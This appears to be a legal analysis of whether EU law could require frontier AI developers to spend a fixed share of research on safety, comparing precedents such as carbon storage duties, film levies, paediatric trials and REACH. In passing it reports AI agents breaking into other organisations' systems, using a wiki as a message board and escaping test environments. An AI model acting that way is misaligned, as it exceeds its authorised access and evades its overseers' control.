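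The AI Act makes it harder to show that national laws are likely to differ. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act* (2026) argues that the Act's main effect is to displace national rules, because it covers almost all AI systems but puts substantive obligations on only a fraction of them. Recital 1 rules out national "restrictions on the development, marketing and use of AI systems" unless the Act authorises them. If this prevents France from adopting a safety share, member states are unlikely to end up with differing shares. A French law on research budgets might still be allowed, because Article 2(8) exempts research before a model's release from the Act. Member states could then legislate, but the EU would have to show that some of them probably would.

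### Updating the AI Act for new risks

If the Act already prevents member states from passing their own laws in this area, the EU can rely on a different argument that does not require new divergence between national laws. It comes from the firearms case, *Czech Republic v European Parliament and Council of the European Union* (2019). A 1991 directive had harmonised the rules on acquiring, possessing and moving civilian guns. After terrorist attacks in Europe, the EU amended it in 2017 to prohibit, among others, certain semi-automatic weapons with large magazines. The Czech government argued that the amendment was meant to fight crime and terrorism and did nothing for trade.

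The Court dismissed the challenge. Once a law under Article 114 has removed the obstacles to trade in the area it harmonises, the legislature may adapt it to "any change in circumstances or development of knowledge". Otherwise the EU could not keep its own rules safe. The Court also read the amendment together with the directive it amended. If it had looked at the amendment alone, the resulting restriction would have been pointless, because the EU could have repealed the directive and adopted a new one that included the stricter rules.

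Defenders of Article 55a could point to much that has changed since Parliament and the Council adopted the AI Act in 2024. At that time, AI systems did little of the research at leading developers. Developers have since handed much of that research to their models, and OpenAI's agents have broken into other organisations' systems. The Act already regulates systemic risk, including risk that arises from a model's development, so defenders could present a duty to do more research on controlling models that pose such risk as an adjustment to that regime.

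The analogy has two problems. First, the gun amendment tightened the kinds of rules already in the original directive, whereas nothing in the AI Act resembles a minimum share of a budget. Second, the Court's formula covers adaptation in the area that the law harmonises, and the Act exempts much of the research in P's budget. Parliament and the Council wrote the exemption and could change it, but a law that enters a new area looks less like an update.

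The Court's point about repeal and re-enactment helps the EU here. The Court chooses the legal basis by a law's main purpose and content, and if the AI Act had contained Article 55a from the start, one article among 113 would hardly have turned it into something other than a law on the AI market. This does not settle the matter, because in *Tobacco Advertising I* the Court examined the individual bans and found that many did nothing for trade. The Court accepts such provisions only if they stop companies from getting round the ones that help trade. Still, the updating argument would probably succeed for a share limited to providers that Article 55 already covers.

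### Whether product law can regulate a research budget

A more basic objection is that Article 55a would not regulate a product. *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council*, a commentary on the AI Act, calls the Act product safety legislation "at heart", and *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) traced much of the original draft to a 2008 decision on product rules. In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and warn that combining the two traditions can fail if it ignores their structural differences.

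A safety share does not fit easily into either of them. Suppose P and a smaller competitor sell equally safe models and each spends 300 million euros a year on safety research. P's research budget is 10 billion euros and the competitor's is 3 billion. Under a 10% floor the competitor complies and P does not, although a customer or a safety inspector could find no difference between the models. Product safety law normally deals with faults in the product, but a developer could breach this floor even if its product had none.

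Even so, the Court has not confined Article 114 to the features of products. In the firearms case it confirmed that the legislature has discretion over the method of harmonisation, especially in technically complex fields, and may require, restrict or prohibit the sale of a product. The roaming regulation set prices. When the Court upheld the directive on storing telecommunications data in 2009, it relied partly on the large investments that differing national storage rules could require from companies. The EU has also used Article 114 to make oil and gas producers contribute to carbon storage. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Competing European Values Under the Spotlight of the AI Act* (2024) points to the European Media Freedom Act, which is primarily about democracy.

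The AI Act already contains rules about how companies are run. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system that includes resource management. It sets no percentage, but it shows that a law about products can also regulate the organisation that makes them if the organisation affects the product. Justifying Article 55a in the same way would require showing that developers who neglect safety research tend to sell more dangerous models. That link is plausible for research on a provider's own models but weaker for its whole research budget.

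The Court held in the short-selling case, *United Kingdom v Parliament and Council* (2014), that Article 114 measures need not be addressed to member states and may include decisions aimed at particular market participants. It was rejecting an argument similar to another possible objection to Article 55a, that Article 114 is for harmonising the laws of member states, while Article 55a would be addressed to perhaps a dozen companies. In a short sale, a trader sells borrowed or not yet acquired shares in the hope that their price will fall. The case concerned an EU regulation that let the European Securities and Markets Authority restrict this practice in an emergency, with measures that could bind individual traders. Niilo Jääskinen, the Court's adviser in the case, had thought this power went beyond harmonisation, according to a press release, *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-270/12*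 (2013). Stanley, in *Super-agencies and the regulation of financial markets*, saw "unequivocal support" in the judgment for an expansive view of the EU's powers.

Under the judgment, a measure still needs a link to the internal market. The emergency powers were part of a regulation that harmonised the supervision of short selling. The authority could use them only for threats with cross-border implications that national authorities had not dealt with adequately.

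To strengthen the link, Article 55a should bar member states from blocking a model because they consider its provider's safety share too low, and from setting a higher share themselves. The 10% would then be a minimum for companies and the same in every member state. This would follow the Act's approach to providers of high-risk systems. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, describes their duties as fully harmonised and designed to let AI circulate freely. If Parliament instead let some governments demand 20%, the law would create the differences between member states that Article 114 is meant to remove.

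The law should also avoid resembling a tax, because Article 114(2) excludes fiscal provisions and EU tax laws generally need unanimity in the Council. Requiring P to pay 700 million euros into a public fund for safety research would look much more like a tax than requiring it to spend an extra 700 million on its own safety research, where it uses the money itself and keeps the results.

### Research policy, industrial policy and the unanimity clause

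Three other Treaty bases either concern research more directly or require no link to the internal market, but each has a serious drawback.

| Legal basis | What it allows | Problem for a safety share |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 179 to 190 TFEU (research) | EU research programmes, cooperation and a European research area | Mainly a power to fund and coordinate |
| Article 173 TFEU (industry) | Support for the competitiveness of industry | Excludes harmonisation of national laws |
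| Article 352 TFEU (unanimity clause) | Action towards a Treaty objective if no other article gives the necessary power | Needs the agreement of every government |

Under the research articles, the EU can fund safety research but can hardly order companies to do it. Its long-standing goal of raising research spending to 3% of economic output applies to whole economies and doesn't bind companies. Article 182(5) is somewhat more promising, because it lets Parliament and the Council adopt the measures necessary for a European research area in which researchers, knowledge and technology circulate freely. Extra safety research does nothing for that circulation if a company keeps the results secret. A required share of safety research combined with a duty to publish, as the AI Futures Project proposes for the United States, would fit the article better, though the legal justification would then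 rest mostly on the duty to publish.

Article 173 would be a poor legal basis even without its ban on harmonisation. It is meant to make European industry more competitive, and a requirement to redirect research money would be an odd way to do that. The ban could also matter if the law were based on Article 114. In *Tobacco Advertising I*, the Court held that the EU may not use other articles to circumvent an express exclusion of harmonisation, but that a genuine internal-market law may still affect the excluded field. Article 55a would therefore be at risk if its recitals presented it as a way to build up a European AI safety industry. Article 173 should be no obstacle if the recitals concentrated on the risks of models sold in the EU.

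Article 352 covers cases where the Treaties set an objective but give no power to pursue it. It requires Parliament's consent and a unanimous Council, so a single government could block the law to protect a large AI company. The German government may agree only after both chambers of the national parliament have passed a law approving the proposal. Article 352 also cannot be used to harmonise national laws where the Treaties exclude harmonisation. It would be available if the Court held that Article 55a did not harmonise anything, as it held for the cooperative society, but governments have not yet reached the consensus needed to use it.

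### Subsidiarity

Under Article 5(3) TEU, the principle of subsidiarity allows the EU to act in this field only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve the aim themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. This test should be easy to meet because a provider sells the same model throughout the EU, the harm can cross borders, and a small member state has little leverage over P. In *Vodafone* the Court accepted that a common approach was justified because retail and wholesale prices depended on each other across borders. If a third of national parliaments' votes support an objection, the Commission must reconsider its proposal, but it may keep the proposal if it gives reasons.

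The argument for subsidiarity can undermine the argument under Article 114. If a government tells the Court that member states are too weak to impose a share on P, it weakens the claim that they would otherwise have imposed different shares. The updating argument avoids this conflict because it does not depend on what member states would otherwise do.

### Regulating research done abroad

Suppose P is an American company and does 95% of its research outside the EU. If it had to devote 10% of its worldwide research to safety, it would have to move money between teams in California because it sells a model in Europe. The EU cannot send inspectors to California without American consent, but it can make compliance a condition of access to its market, and fine P or exclude its models if P refuses.

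The AI Act already works this way to some extent, since it covers providers that place models on the EU market wherever they are established. Under Recital 106, these providers should also follow EU copyright rules "regardless of the jurisdiction" in which they trained their models, so that nobody gains an advantage from lower standards elsewhere. This is only a recital, but Parliament and the Council evidently saw no general bar to conditions on what a provider does abroad.

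The leading judgment on such conditions is *Air Transport Association of America* (C-366/10), from 2011. The EU had included flights to and from its airports in its emissions trading scheme, in which companies must hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The scheme counted emissions from the whole flight, including the parts over other countries and the high seas. On a flight from San Francisco to London used as an example in the case, only about 9% of the emissions occurred in EU airspace. American airlines argued that the EU was regulating foreign territory.

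The Court upheld the scheme because it applied only to aircraft physically present at an EU airport, and the EU may make a commercial activity on its territory conditional on meeting its criteria. This held even though some of the pollution affecting the EU began elsewhere. By the same reasoning, P enters EU jurisdiction when it places a model on the EU market, and the EU may take account of how P developed it.

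But the scheme did not cover an airline's other flights. An airline that flew from San Francisco to London needed allowances for that flight, but not for its flights between Denver and Chicago. An obligation set as a share of all P's research would be like requiring allowances for both. P's research on a model for American customers only, or on a project it later abandons, has no obvious connection with the European market.

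The best reply is that AI research is harder to divide than flights are. P may use one discovery in every model it sells, and the same model serves customers in Paris and Chicago. Research on that model is like one long flight that lands in Europe. The Court also accepted in *Intel* (2017), a competition case, that EU law can apply to conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the EU. OpenAI's agents used a wiki in Austria as a message board, so even research elsewhere can affect computers in the EU. But it would be much harder to show such an effect for each part of P's research budget.

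A judgment on cosmetics comes closer to regulating research itself. EU law, again based on what is now Article 114, prohibits the sale of cosmetics whose ingredients were tested on animals to meet its requirements. In *European Federation for Cosmetic Ingredients* (C-592/14, 2016), companies had tested ingredients outside the EU because China and Japan required it. The Court held that the ban could apply to such products, wherever the tests took place, if a company used the results to prove the products safe for the EU market. The judgment supports a rule about foreign research on models sold in the EU, but gives little support to a rule about a provider's other research.

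After *Google v CNIL* (C-507/17, 2019), a worldwide duty would have to be explicit in the legislation. The French data protection authority had fined Google for removing certain search results only from the European versions of its search engine. The Court held that EU law did not require worldwide removal, because many countries do not recognise a right to removal or balance privacy and access to information differently, and nothing in the legislation showed that Parliament and the Council had chosen a worldwide duty. It added that they had the power to choose one. If Article 55a referred to "research resources" without mentioning those outside the EU, P could argue that only its research in the EU counted.

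The judgment's concern about other countries' choices is less serious for a safety share than for search results. If the United States required a 15% share and the EU 10%, P could satisfy both with the same research, provided the definitions matched. A worldwide removal order, by contrast, hides a search result even in countries that want their citizens to see it. The US and EU laws would conflict, however, if the United States forbade its companies to comply with the EU law or to show their research accounts to a foreign regulator.

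The aviation scheme shows that winning in court may not be enough. In 2012 the United States passed a law allowing its government to forbid American airlines from taking part, and China and other countries also objected. The EU then suspended the scheme for flights to and from most countries outside Europe. The EU would face similar pressure if it tried to redirect the research spending of leading American AI companies.

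### Which research to count

The EU could define R, the total research resources in the ratio, in at least four ways. Assume that P spends 80% of its research budget on models it offers in the EU, earns 25% of its turnover there and does 5% of its research there. Assume also that safety makes up 3% of each part.

| What counts as R | R (million euros) | Shift needed for 10% | P's worldwide share afterwards |
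|---|---|---|---|
| All research worldwide | 10,000 | 700 | 10% |
| Research on models offered in the EU | 8,000 | 560 | 8.6% |
| Worldwide research, scaled by EU turnover | 2,500 | 175 | 4.8% |
| Research done in the EU | 500 | 35 | 3.4% |

Counting only research done in the EU would be the safest option under the case law on territory, but it would achieve very little. P could meet the floor by moving 39 million euros' worth of existing safety work from California to Europe, without increasing the total. It could also move 350 million euros' worth of other research out of the EU. A European developer with all its laboratories in the EU could do neither and would face the full 10%, so the law would put it at a disadvantage against P in its home market.

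Scaling by turnover would treat the two companies more evenly and limit the EU's claim to the EU part of P's business. But risk does not scale with sales. If P earned only 5% of its turnover in Europe, the required shift would fall to 35 million euros, even though its model could do just as much damage there.

Research on models offered in the EU is the measure that best fits the aviation and cosmetics judgments. It is also closest to the existing Act, which helps support Article 114 as the legal basis. But this research is hard to separate in the accounts, because nobody knows at the start of a project which models will use the results. The law could count every research project unless the provider shows that it serves only models the provider does not offer in the EU. P could then exclude up to 2 billion euros of research from R, but it would have to keep separate accounts and let an auditor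 see them.

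## Existing duties to spend, invest or do research

If Article 55a came before the Court of Justice, both sides would compare it with duties that companies already have. EU law requires companies to build carbon storage, test medicines on children, study the hazards of chemicals and pay for sewage treatment. It also lets member states require broadcasters and streaming services to invest in films. Some of these duties have survived court challenges, and others are still before the courts. No EU law, however, appears to require companies to spend a minimum share of their research budget on a particular purpose.

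### Carbon storage by oil and gas producers

Article 23 of the Net-Zero Industry Act, a 2024 regulation adopted under Article 114 TFEU, requires oil and gas producers to provide storage sites for carbon dioxide. By 2030, they must together be able to inject 50 million tonnes a year underground. The carbon dioxide would come from cement works and other factories that cannot easily avoid emitting it.

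Each producer's part depends on how much oil and gas it extracted in the EU from 2020 to 2023:

contribution = 50 million tonnes × (its production / production of all companies under the duty)

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1477* (2025) exempts companies that extracted less than 610,000 tonnes of oil equivalent in those four years and together account for less than 5% of EU production. The other 44 must still provide the full 50 million tonnes, so each contributes about 5% more than it would if nobody were exempt. The European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2025/1479* (2025) lists the resulting contributions. The Dutch producer NAM must provide the most, 6.35 million tonnes a year, and the five largest contributors together provide 47% of the target. Under a safety share, by contrast, exempting one provider would not increase what Provider P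 owes, because each company would calculate its own ratio.

The stated reason for choosing these companies is that they can do the work. Recital 43 of the Act, quoted in the European Commission's *Progress towards reaching the Union-wide target for CO2 injection capacity* (2026), refers to the industry's "assets, skills and knowledge" and its depleted fields, which could become storage sites. The Act also tries to solve a timing problem. Factories won't pay to capture carbon dioxide if they have nowhere to store it, and nobody wants to build storage without customers.

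This reasoning applies well to AI. Much safety research needs access to the most capable models, large numbers of chips and people who know how the models were trained, and the leading developers have all three. They also create the risk that the research is meant to reduce, whereas oil producers must store emissions from cement works they do not run.

However, the Act requires a result without fixing how much producers spend on it, whereas a safety share would fix only the spending. To comply with the Act, a producer needs a permit to inject its assigned amount for at least five years and, for example, a storage contract with at least one customer. It can build the site itself, join other producers or pay a specialist, and it spends less if it finds a cheap site. Under a safety share, P could spend 1 billion euros a year on safety research, learn nothing useful and still comply. Producers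 can also earn money by selling storage as a service, while most safety research has no separate customers.

### The producers' court cases

In October 2025, producers brought 15 actions before the General Court. Bellona's *Article 23 on Trial* (2026), a brief from an environmental organisation that supports the duty, counts twelve groups of applicants, which together account for more than 65% of the storage target. Carbon Pulse's *Brussels presses oil and gas majors to move faster* (2026) counts 19 companies, some of which probably sued together.

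By Bellona's count, all twelve groups argue that the duty is disproportionate, and eleven invoke their commercial freedom. The Official Journal of the European Union's *RockRose (NL) CS1 v Commission* (2025), the notice of one of the cases, cites Article 16 of the Charter. ExxonMobil's subsidiaries also deny that the EU had the power to adopt the duty. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *ExxonMobil Producing Netherlands and Mobil Erdgas-Erdöl v Commission* (2025), they contest Article 114 as its legal basis and say that the duty breaches subsidiarity. P could make all these arguments against Article 55a, so the judgments will probably be the best guide to how the EU courts would treat a safety share.

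Bellona replies on the legal basis that the Act exists to create a European market for carbon storage, in which a factory in one member state can buy storage in another. That is a good argument for Article 23, but it is hard to apply to safety research, because making P do more of it creates no new market and helps nobody sell a service across a border.

Much of the dispute is about whether the companies can meet the deadline. The Commission's progress report gives both sides something to use:

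- Only 16 of the 44 companies confirmed in their 2025 plans that they would provide their assigned amount.
- The EU sites named in the plans could take at most 29 million tonnes a year by 2030, or 58% of the target.
- By March 2026, national authorities had permitted three sites, with a combined capacity of 3.54 million tonnes.
- The factories known to be planning to capture carbon dioxide would fill about 64% of the 50 million tonnes.

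Several of the producers commissioned a report from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which expects 32.5 million tonnes of injection capacity by 2030 and estimates that a storage project takes about seven years. Bellona prefers an estimate of 43 million tonnes. It argues that sites need only a permit and a contract by 2030, and that Wood Mackenzie wrongly assumed they must be operating by then, which could lengthen each project by up to three and a half years. However, the Act defines injection capacity by reference to an "operational" site, which gives the producers a counterargument.

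P would find it harder to claim that a 10% share is impossible, since it can move money between projects much faster than anyone can open a storage site. It could more plausibly argue that it cannot spend another 700 million euros a year *well*, because there are too few experienced safety researchers. Parliament and the Council could weaken that argument by raising the share in steps. Under Article 23, the Commission must check in 2028 whether storage, demand and pipelines are badly out of balance, and if they are, a member state can ask for a later deadline.

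Ten of the groups also complain of unequal treatment, for instance because coal producers and companies that import oil and gas have no such duty. Bellona replies that these companies lack the same knowledge of European rock formations. Anyone challenging P on this ground would most obviously point to AI providers below the systemic-risk threshold, and the EU could answer that their models are less dangerous.

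*Recommendations for amendments to NZIA* (2026), from the producers' association IOGP Europe, calls the duty retroactive because it depends on past production. Bellona answers that the law uses production from 2020 to 2023 only to divide up future work and changes nothing about that production. A simple safety share would avoid this argument because it would compare S and R in the same year. The argument could return if the law also set a minimum amount based on P's past research budget, to stop P from complying by cutting research.

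In 2023 the same association described the storage duty as "crucial", though it also asked for a pragmatic version. The companies sued after the Commission published their names and individual amounts. Ardiff and Sundvor, who work for a group that defends the duty in court, describe this as a familiar gap between an industry's stated aims and its resistance to binding rules. AI developers that support more safety research in principle could likewise change their minds when they learn how much it would cost them.

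The producers also object that the Commission carried out no formal impact assessment. The Commission said it had acted urgently because of the energy crisis and new American subsidies for clean technology. The proposal for a safety share would be easier to defend if it included published estimates of the cost to providers and the research funded at different percentages.

The cases do not suspend the duty, as Ardiff and Sundvor note, and no judgment had been reported by early December 2026. In November, ExxonMobil also began arbitration against the EU under the Energy Charter Treaty (George, 2026, *ExxonMobil Challenges EU Carbon Capture Mandates Under ECT*). The treaty protects investments in energy, so an AI developer could not use it. Arbitrators can award compensation under the treaty but cannot annul an EU law. The EU left the treaty in 2025, but older investments keep its protection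 for 20 years.

### Investment in films

The Court of Justice has upheld a Spanish rule that required television broadcasters to spend 5% of the previous year's operating revenue on cinema films and European films made for television. As the European Audiovisual Observatory explains, 60% of that money had to go to films originally made in one of Spain's official languages. UTECA, an association of commercial broadcasters, had challenged the rules in Spain's Supreme Court, which referred the case to the Court of Justice.

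In *UTECA* (C-222/07, 2009), the Court of Justice found both rules compatible with EU law. An EU directive on television allowed member states to set stricter rules for their own broadcasters, and the Court saw no sign that the 5% duty restricted free movement. The language rule did restrict it, because most of the money would go to Spanish producers, but Spain's aim of protecting its languages justified the restriction. The rule affected 3% of revenue (60% of 5%), which the Court did not consider excessive. The Court also held that the money was not State aid.

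For P, a 10% floor on all research spending would mean 1 billion euros a year for safety. That is 5% of its worldwide turnover, the same percentage as in Spain, but 20% of its EU turnover, because P earns only a quarter of its turnover in the EU. The worldwide figure is misleading as a comparison because Spain applied its percentage to the broadcasters under its own jurisdiction.

*UTECA* is also weaker support than it first appears. The percentage came from national law, so the case did not test whether the EU itself has the power to set one. The Charter became binding nine months after the judgment, and the Court did not weigh the 5% against the freedom to conduct a business. The Spanish law was meant to get more films made, and spending money on films does that. Safety research is only a means of reducing risk, and spending 1 billion euros on it may reduce risk a lot or very little.

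In 2018 the EU extended the idea to streaming services. Article 13 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive allows a member state to demand contributions from a service that targets its viewers but is based in another member state. The EU adopted the directive under its powers over cross-border services. The contributions must be proportionate and non-discriminatory, and the state may count only the revenue that the service earns in its territory. The directive does not set what percentage of that revenue a state may demand. Services with a low turnover or a small audience are exempt.

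The film rules' limit to local revenue supports scaling R by the share of P's turnover earned in the EU. P would then owe 250 million euros of safety research in total, or 5% of its EU turnover. This version of a safety share is closest to the film rules, but it would achieve much less than a floor on worldwide research.

### The Belgian streaming cases

The French-speaking Community of Belgium has gone much further than Spain, with a rate that rises with turnover to a maximum of 9.5%. Companies can either invest in films and programmes, by co-producing, commissioning or buying them in advance, or pay the Community's film centre (Hermanns, 2026, *Netflix's challenge to the new system of contributions to audiovisual production*).

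Netflix called the rate disproportionate, discriminatory and far too high for such a small market. On 26 March 2026 the Belgian Constitutional Court rejected most of its case. The judges accepted that 9.5% was higher than in most other EU countries but did not find it disproportionate, as The Brussels Times' *Netflix loses legal battle against Belgium's French-speaking community* reported. *The case of Netflix versus the French speaking community in Belgium*, by the law firm CMS, sets out part of the reasoning. At least 35% of the investment must go to Belgian works in French, which comes to 3.3% of turnover at the maximum rate, close to the 3% in *UTECA*. The court also relied on *UTECA* in holding that the scheme was not State aid.

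The Constitutional Court then referred five questions to the Court of Justice. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Belgian Court Backs Streaming Levy, Sends Questions to EU Judges* (2026), one disputed point is whether payments for the rights to existing works should count as investment. If they do, Netflix can meet part of the duty without paying for anything new. Deciding what belongs in S raises the same problem, because P could meet part of a safety share by relabelling existing projects. The percentage is largely settled in Belgium, and much of the remaining dispute is about the definition of investment.

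The answers will probably not come before 2027, and they may affect other schemes. Google, Meta and TikTok announced in late 2024 that they would contest similar Flemish rules (Belga News Agency, *Netflix appeals French Community's "disproportionate" production support rules in court*). The Court of Justice has also accepted a charge with no option to invest, finding in 2022 that EU law did not prevent Portugal from charging pay-TV operators to support film (Pekic, *Court*, 2022).

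An option to pay could also be useful in a safety share. If P could not spend the money well itself, it could give 700 million euros a year to independent researchers. This would partly answer the objection that the company has too few safety researchers, but the outside researchers would need access to P's models. If P paid into a public fund instead, the obligation would again resemble a tax.

### Studies of medicines in children

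Unlike the film rules, which require companies to spend money, EU medicines law requires them to do research. Companies used to test many medicines only on adults because the market for children was too small to pay for separate trials, so doctors gave children medicines that had not been tested on them. Regulation 1901/2006, adopted under the predecessor of Article 114 TFEU, changed this by making research in children a condition of selling new medicines.

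A company that develops a new medicine must propose a paediatric investigation plan to the European Medicines Agency, describing which studies it will do in children, how and when. The agency can demand changes before agreeing. It can also let the company postpone the studies until more is known about the effects on adults, or waive them, for example if the disease occurs only in adults. When the company applies to sell the medicine, it must include the results or show that it has a waiver or postponement.

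The company pays for the studies. If it completes the plan and meets some further conditions, it can get six more months of patent-like protection for the medicine. This reward does not depend on whether the medicine works in children, since a negative result is also useful to doctors. For a medicine with EU sales of 1 billion euros a year, six months could protect up to 500 million euros in sales.

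The company Nycomed sought a waiver for a substance that makes the heart easier to see on ultrasound scans, arguing that the disease it was meant to detect affected only adults. The agency refused because the substance could show heart problems that also occur in children, and the General Court upheld the refusal in *Nycomed Danmark* (2011). A company therefore cannot avoid the research simply by describing its product narrowly.

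This is the closest existing match for a duty on companies to investigate the dangers of what they sell at their own expense. It also shows that Article 114 can support a research duty. But the agency bases the amount of work on what doctors need to know about one medicine, not on the company's research budget. A company with no new medicines therefore has no studies to do, whereas P would owe its 10% every year, whatever it released.

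### Data on the safety of chemicals

The chemicals regulation REACH is also based on the predecessor of Article 114. Anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must generally register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its hazards. More data are required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. If the data do not exist, the company may have to produce them, though it should avoid animal tests where it can. Companies may not sell a substance that lacks the required registration. The reasoning is that whoever puts a chemical on the market should find out whether it is safe.

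The main judgment, *S.P.C.M.* (C-558/07, 2009), concerned plastics and other polymers, which are long chains of smaller molecules called monomers. Companies do not have to register polymers, but Article 6(3) of REACH requires them to register the monomers in those polymers above certain quantities. Several companies objected that these monomers had already reacted and no longer existed separately. The Court held that the duty covers reacted monomers and, as Heselhaus summarises, breaches neither proportionality nor equal treatment.

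The Court took into account that the number of monomers was limited and that companies could share data to reduce their costs. It also considered fair competition, because European manufacturers had to register their monomers and importers would otherwise have had an advantage. If European developers had the same duty, P could not object to a safety share merely because it does its research in California.

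Cost-sharing would work less well under a safety share than under REACH. Suppose five developers need the same 100-million-euro study of how models deceive their testers. If they share it, each pays 20 million and gets the results. That would satisfy a duty to produce the data, as under REACH. But if the duty were to spend a percentage, each developer could count only its own 20 million and would have to spend the remaining 80 million on something else.

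REACH also lets the agency order research beyond the standard tests if it has concerns about a substance. In *BASF Grenzach* (2019), the General Court upheld an order for further studies, including tests on rats and fish, of triclosan, a disinfectant used in cosmetics. A new law could expressly give the AI Office a similar power to order research into a particular model, a power that Article 93 of the AI Act does not clearly provide.

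### Sewage treatment paid for by producers

The 2024 wastewater directive (Directive 2024/3019) has the clearest connection between those who pay and the harm. Medicines and cosmetics leave small amounts of chemicals in sewage that ordinary treatment does not remove. Under Article 9, their producers must pay at least 80% of the cost of an additional treatment stage at larger plants. The EU adopted the directive under Article 192 TFEU, its power over the environment, and justified charging producers by the Treaty principle that the polluter should pay.

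The 80% is a share of treatment costs, and each producer's part depends on the quantity and hazard of the substances it sells. If the additional treatment costs 10 million euros a year, producers must pay at least 8 million. A company responsible for 5% of the hazard-weighted pollution would pay at least 400,000 euros, whatever its turnover or research budget. It can lower its bill by changing its products, and it need not pay if the substances in them break down quickly in wastewater. Under a safety share, by contrast, P would owe the same 10% however safe it had made its models.

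The challenges began in March 2025, when Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul Article 9(1) (Case C-193/25; Official Journal of the European Union, 2025). Poland argues that other products release the same substances and that the cost is excessive, according to Cuatrecasas' *The impact of Wastewater Directive on pharmaceuticals and cosmetics*. Companies and trade associations also sued, but the General Court dismissed their actions as inadmissible on 18 February 2026 because the directive did not single out any of the applicants, according to Renewable Matter. EFPIA, the drug industry's European association, pointed out that the judges had not decided whether the directive was valid.

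Two pharmaceutical associations challenged Ireland's planned national rules. On 20 May 2026, the Irish High Court referred questions about the producers' duty to the Court of Justice, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Is the polluter paying?* This case and Poland's could therefore both lead to a ruling on the substance.

A ruling against Poland could help a defender of Article 55a. P's models are a much more direct source of the risk they pose than any one medicine is of water pollution. But the Treaty's polluter-pays principle applies to environmental policy and has no equivalent for AI. Also, the equipment drug companies pay for removes a known pollutant, whereas nobody can say how much risk 700 million euros of safety research would remove.

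### How closely the duties resemble a safety share

| Duty | Fixed percentage or defined result | Tie to a product | Own research or payment | Link between payer and harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share | Percentage of research resources | Weak, unless R covers only models offered in the EU | Own research | Direct for the provider's own models |
| Carbon storage | Result: tonnes of capacity | None; past production sets the amount | Own investment or a contract with others | Weak; producers have the skills and sites |
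| Film investment | Percentage of revenue | The company's television or streaming service | Investment, or in some countries a payment | None; the aim is cultural |
| Medicines for children | Result: agreed studies | Each medicine | Own research | Direct; the company wants to sell the medicine |
| Chemicals | Result: data on hazards | Each substance | Own research or shared data | Direct; the company makes or imports the substance |
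| Wastewater | At least 80% of the cost of treatment | Substances in medicines and cosmetics | Payment | Direct in principle, but disputed |

The rules on medicines for children are the strongest precedent for a safety share. They show that the EU can use its internal-market power to make companies do research they would not choose to do, and that it can base the duty on what a product might do to people. *UTECA* supports a percentage requirement but not the EU's power to set one, and REACH supports a research duty but not a fixed budget.

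A different law, based on the medicines model, could require P to agree a research plan with the AI Office for each new AI model, covering the dangers that nobody yet understands. If the plan required P to find out why its agents escape from test environments, P would have to do the work whether it cost 50 million euros or 2 billion. This law would be easier to defend than a flat 10%, but the AI Office's small evaluation unit would need more experts to judge each plan.

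A ruling on carbon storage could change this ranking. If the General Court upholds Article 23, its judgment will be the first to confirm that Article 114 allows the EU to require a small group of companies to invest their own capital in a public aim. If the producers win on the legal basis, Article 55a would be very hard to defend, because its connection with the internal market is weaker than that of a law creating a market for carbon storage.

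## How the freedom to conduct a business applies

Most of the oil and gas producers suing over carbon storage invoke their freedom to conduct a business, and Provider P would do the same against Article 55a. Even if Article 55a had a valid legal basis, the Court of Justice could still strike it down for breaching the Charter, as it did with the directive on storing telecommunications data.

### What Article 16 protects, and for whom

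Article 16 of the Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business, with the qualification "in accordance with Union law and national laws and practices". The official Explanations to the Charter, which courts must take into account, trace the right to earlier judgments on the freedom to trade and to make contracts, and to the Treaty's commitment to free competition. Article 16 covers all three, and freedom of contract includes choosing whom to deal with and what to charge.

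Articles 15 and 17 give people a "right" to work and to own property, whereas Article 16 only "recognises" the freedom to conduct a business and ties it to existing law. In *Sky Österreich v ORF* (2013), the Court of Justice inferred from this difference in wording that public authorities may limit the freedom through a "broad range of interventions" in the public interest. The Court did not read the words "in accordance with Union law" literally, because every EU law would then comply with Article 16 by definition. A limit must still meet the conditions in Article 52(1).

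A company can rely on the right even if its owners are foreign. A French group held 89% of the Greek cement maker in *AGET Iraklis* (2016), and the applicant in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025) was the Luxembourg subsidiary of an American company. P could therefore bring its claim through a European subsidiary. Its American parent could probably rely on Article 16 too, because the article is not reserved for EU citizens, and the EU courts have accepted that foreign banks can invoke Charter rights against sanctions.

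### Control over a company's own resources

The judgment closest to P's complaint is *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014). Customers of UPC, an Austrian internet provider, could use a website that offered films without the copyright holders' consent. Two film companies obtained a court order requiring UPC to block the site, and an appeal court let UPC choose the method. UPC objected that people could get around any block and that some methods were far too expensive.

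The Court held that the freedom to conduct a business includes a company's right to use its economic, technical and financial resources freely, "within the limits of its liability for its own acts". An order restricts this right if it forces the company to take measures that may

- cost it a significant amount,
- considerably affect how it organises its activities, or
- require difficult and complex technical solutions.

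A safety share limits this freedom directly. UPC's costs were a side effect of having to block a website, but a safety share is solely an instruction about how to use staff, chips and money. A 10% floor on all research spending would make P redirect 700 million euros a year and reorganise its laboratories. Even a 10% floor on staff spending, which P already meets, would probably count as a limit, because P could no longer cut its safety staff from 12% to 5%.

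The Court nevertheless found that the order left the "very substance" of UPC's freedom intact, because UPC could choose the measures that suited it best and could avoid a penalty by proving that it had taken all reasonable ones. It would not have to make "unbearable sacrifices", which the Court considered fair partly because UPC had not infringed the copyright itself.

P would have only the first of these protections. It could choose its own safety projects, but under a simple floor it would break the law at 9.9%, however hard it had tried to reach 10%. Parliament and the Council could add a defence for a provider that proves it took all reasonable steps, such as advertising posts it could not fill. But P has a weaker claim to leniency than UPC, because it builds the models that create the risk.

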